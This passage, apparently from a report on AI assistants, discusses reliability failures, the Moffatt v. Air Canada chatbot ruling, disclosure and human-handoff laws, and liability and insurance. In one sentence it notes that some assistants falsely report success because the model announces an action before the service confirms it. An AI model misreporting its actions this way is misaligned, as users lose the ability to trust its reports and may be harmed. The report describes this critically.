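Apple abandoned its hybrid design, and Alexa+, which is a hybrid, has had the worst reviews, so joining an old system to a new one may cause some of the delay. But it can't be the whole cause, because Siri is also slow at pausing audio and opening a garage. The common factor is that a language model now handles commands that a small classifier used to sort in a few thousandths of a second. If the model needs one second to choose an action, a light comes on at least about a second late, and later if the assistant writes its reply first. Google's November updates cut the wait for common commands, so companies can reduce this delay without giving up the model.

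Pogue suspects a rushed release, and guesses that Amazon's executives shipped Alexa+ knowing they could fix it later, although 18 months passed between the announcement and the first customers. Even so, some of the advertised features, such as sending texts and making a podcast on request, did not work for him at all, and Google released an assistant that sometimes failed to set a sleep timer. Ordinary testing could have caught faults like these. Apple waited longer and got better reviews, but it also changed its design and its managers in the same period, so nobody can tell how much the extra time helped.

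The number of connections explains more of the outright failures. These reports mention Spotify, Ring, Grubhub, a thermostat, a curtain, a Sonos speaker, a cheap plug and Telegram, each with its own accounts, permissions and ways of failing. Developers had years to fix each connection in the old assistants. In a new system, they have to carry over those fixes or find the faults again. Calendars, which involve a few well-defined actions, worked well for both Pogue and Wroclawski. This explanation also fits Grush's finding that Google's own speakers did better than other companies'. It doesn't explain the false reports of success, which come from letting the model announce an action before the service has confirmed it.

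Finally, people notice failures in tasks they repeat. Suppose somebody gives an assistant five routine commands a day:

| Success rate per command | Chance of a month without a failure | Chance of a year without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 86% | 16% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 83% |

A 99% success rate would be a top score on almost any test of language models, yet most of these users would meet a failure within a month. To have an even chance of cancelling 1,000 alarms without a failure, Roose would need each attempt to succeed 99.93% of the time. A wrong answer about Greek mythology is easier to forgive, partly because the old assistant could seldom answer such questions. This difference probably makes the rebuilt assistants sound worse in reviews than they are overall. The failures are still real, though, and an alarm that doesn't ring matters more than a good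 bedtime story.

*Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a more cautious approach in Home Assistant, free software for controlling a home. Its voice assistant, Assist, uses no language model and handles a fixed list of mostly household commands. Users who want answers to open-ended questions can add a model of their choice. Owners of Google's speakers don't have this choice. A household that switches to Gemini can't switch back, and Google will end support for the old assistant on 2 August 2027.

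## Who is responsible for what the assistant says?

An airline's assistant that misstates a refund rule can do more harm than a speaker that plays the wrong song, because a customer may buy a ticket they would not otherwise have bought. Either the customer or the airline then has to bear the loss. In the best-known case of this kind, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay.

### The bereavement fare

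*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes an exchange with the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by submitting a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that the policy did not apply once the travel was over.

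Moffatt bought a full-price ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day, bought the return ticket five days later, and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

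Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many retellings, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), attribute that idea to the airline, but it was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's unexplained argument. He concluded that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

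The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. The table applies them to the earlier insulin example, in which the airline's assistant wrongly told a passenger that the hold never gets cold.

| What the customer must prove | Moffatt's case | The insulin answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Yes, as a business serving a consumer | The same |
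| The statement was false or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own page | Some of the holds are unheated |
| The company was careless | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate | Depends on how the airline tested and limited the model |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Nothing told Moffatt that one part of the site was less accurate than another | Likely, unless the reply carried a clear warning |
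| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for full fare | Ruined insulin, and possibly illness |

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement price, and 812.02 dollars in all with interest and the tribunal's fee. (The decision contains two slips of ten dollars, both in the airline's favour. Its own figures give damages of 670.88.)

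### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal handles claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Neither side seems to have made its strongest case. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never produced them, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Another airline might produce such terms, and a court would then have to decide whether they protect it from liability for what its chatbot says.

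The ruling also depends on the airline having been careless, and Rivers did not say how much care would have been enough. This matters for language models because no amount of testing brings their error rate to zero. An airline that had tested thousands of conversations, tied the model to current documents and checked its replies could argue that one false answer was bad luck. That argument would not be available to an airline that had connected a model to its website without such precautions.

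It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply contained a working link to the relevant page. The chatbot was probably an older type that gave prepared answers, and somebody at the airline had written this one wrongly or failed to update it when the policy changed. PYMNTS nevertheless treats the reply as an example of AI filling a gap with an invented policy.

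The reasoning applies to both kinds of assistant, but the evidence would differ. A wrong prepared answer reaches every customer who asks, and an engineer can find it and correct it once. A model may give a false answer to one customer and a true one to the next, so the airline can't find out what it told a customer by asking the model again. The airline needs its own record of each conversation, including the passages the search returned and the version of the model. Without that record, the only evidence will be the customer's screenshot, like the one Moffatt had.

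Regulators have taken a similar position. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a September 2026 joint statement by three New York City agencies saying that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive claim "because it was generated by a chatbot". The statement announced no new legal standard. In October, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed turning the principle into a rule, which would prevent a company from citing the technology it used as a defense against any violation the department polices.

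### Telling customers that it is a machine

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks to people to make sure they know they are talking to an AI, by the first exchange at the latest, unless this is obvious from the context. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company that has an assistant built and runs it under its own name counts as the provider, so the airline can't leave this duty to the firm that supplies the model.

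California's new customer-service law has a similar rule for large businesses (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). A company may not present a customer-service chatbot as a human, and must give clear notice if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The law defines such a chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses". The airline's old assistant, with its forty intents and prepared sentences, may fall outside that definition, but adding a language model would very likely bring it in.

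New York's proposal makes no such distinction. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a company would have to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person, even if the system is only a phone menu. These laws discourage emails like the one Cursor's support bot signed "Sam".

### Getting through to a person

California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. During normal business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person with an ordinary command or menu choice, on every channel where the company offers support. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and the total wait should not exceed an hour.

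The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), whose bill it was, named travel arrangements among the services that people lose access to when they can't reach anybody. An earlier draft allowed only five minutes. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that fixed limits were too rigid because demand for support rises and falls. The final law addresses much of that objection. It excuses delays caused by emergencies and technical outages, and a company meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply. These provisions probably protect an airline when a storm grounds half its fleet, but not one that is regularly understaffed.

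Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarises New York's proposal as a duty to connect people to a human agent quickly, but the draft that Brinsa describes is looser. If an automated system offers no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation, and the company could try to prove otherwise. Companies would usually comply by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is too long, the company could instead offer one of seven alternatives, including a callback with a stated time.

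| | California (AB 1609) | New York City (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed on 20 October 2026, no start date |
| Which businesses | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Any that do business in the city |
| Wrong answers | Not covered | Repeated wrong or irrelevant answers can count as a deceptive practice |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus repayment to customers |
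| Who enforces it | Public prosecutors; customers can't sue under it | The city's consumer agency |

*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) is the source for the fines and scope of New York's proposed rule. The agency scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said companies would get a transition period once the rule took effect. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, notes that the agency can also ask a court to order a company to change its practices, and that it has been willing to pursue individuals as well as companies.

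Neither text, as far as it is public, makes clear how California would count violations. If each customer counted separately, ignoring 200 customers' requests to speak to a person could cost up to $1,995,000. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the fine as up to $5,000 per violation, but that limit applies only to the first violation and is higher for later ones.

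These rules help customers who know that something has gone wrong. A passenger who believes the false answer about insulin would not ask for a person, so the insulin could be ruined even if the airline met every deadline in California. New York would also require companies to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations resolved the problem without a transfer to a person and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the past 72 hours. The second count would expose an assistant that wears people down, but a conversation that left a customer believing a false answer would look resolved. That customer would still depend on the law that Moffatt used.

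A company can follow these rules and still serve customers badly. Neither law requires it to offer a human worker before the customer asks, and at Taobao, customers who were transferred to a worker only after they had become upset were among the least satisfied.

### Which replies are worth generating?

If the company answers for every statement, it can compare what a generated reply saves with what a wrong one costs. Suppose each reply saves the airline $5 in staff time. The saving disappears when:

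error rate = saving per reply ÷ loss from a wrong reply

| Question | Loss if the reply is wrong | Error rate at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Which train goes to the airport? | $20 | 25% |
| What does it cost to bring a cello? | $80 | 6% |
| Can I get the fare back after I travel? | $650 | 0.8% |

A language model working from good documents can probably stay under 6%, but 0.8% would be hard to reach. T-Tech's grounded assistant made an error in about one conversation in ten, though not all of these were false statements. This is another reason for the airline to use fixed text for refunds. A dollar figure makes little sense for insulin, because the worst loss is somebody's health.

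The saving is also smaller for disputes about money, because a person ends up handling many of them. According to Brinsa, the city supports its proposal with a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner. Among people who had used a chatbot, the resolution rate was 58% for returns and cancellations but only 17% for billing disputes. If the assistant saves $5 in only 17% of refund disputes, its average saving is 85 cents, which an error rate of about 0.13% would cancel out. Newer models would presumably do better than the chatbots of 2023.

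Few customers with a $650 loss will spend a year pursuing it, so an airline's expected bill is much smaller than the table implies. That is a poor reason to generate the reply, because customers who don't pursue the loss still bear it. A company that counts only the claims it pays will also treat an assistant as accurate when the customers it misled have given up.

### Do disclaimers help?

Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule in its reply, but the airline was still held liable. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A general notice such as "AI can make mistakes, please check our website" asks them to do that, so it is probably weak protection, although the decision mentions no such notice and so didn't settle the point. Telling users that the assistant is a machine would not make its statements more accurate. Tessa's replies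 carried disclaimers, and the eating disorders charity still had to take it down.

A specific warning should work better than a general one. From "I can't approve refunds. Our refunds team will confirm by email before you book", the customer learns which statement not to rely on and where to get a reliable one. This makes it less reasonable to rely on a mistaken promise from the assistant, and may also prevent the loss. Better still, the reply can quote the relevant sentence of the fare rules, so that the customer can check the assistant's summary against it.

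The airline also needs a policy for the promises that get through. Moffatt bought tickets because of what the chatbot wrote. A passenger who already holds a non-refundable ticket and argues until the model promises an exception has lost nothing by believing it. That passenger's claim for misrepresentation would be much weaker, though a court might treat the promise differently under contract law. In a case like Moffatt's, paying at once is usually cheaper than arguing. Air Canada could have settled for about 650 dollars in February 2023 but did not, and lawyers now cite the resulting case about chatbots.

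### Suppliers and insurers

Moffatt had no dealings with whoever built the chatbot, and the tribunal ordered only Air Canada to pay. Whether a company can recover the money from its supplier depends on the contract between them. Standard terms for language models usually offer the service "as is", leave the customer to check the output, and cap the supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees. If an airline paid $20,000 a year for the model, about thirty refunds of $650 would use up the cap, even if the supplier accepted fault.

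A company that buys a finished assistant may be able to negotiate better terms than one that buys access to a model. It should ask for advance notice of every software change, the right to refuse a change until it has run its own tests, and the supplier's help in reconstructing disputed conversations. Terms like these might have prevented the dispute over Tessa's upgrade.

Prices also affect behaviour. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer to a person into their products ahead of California's deadline, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes a cost of handing over, but it also means Zendesk earns more when its assistant keeps the customer, the incentive that made the containment rate misleading.

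Insurance fills only some of the gap. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that let general liability policies exclude claims arising from generative AI. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusion could matter for the ruined insulin. A wrongly promised refund is a purely financial loss, which companies normally insure under a separate policy for professional errors. They need to check that policy for AI exclusions too.

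Armilla, a Canadian firm, also began selling a specialist policy for the failures of AI tools in 2025, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays only if the tool does worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, so it would not pay out for an assistant that has always given false answers to 3% of customers.
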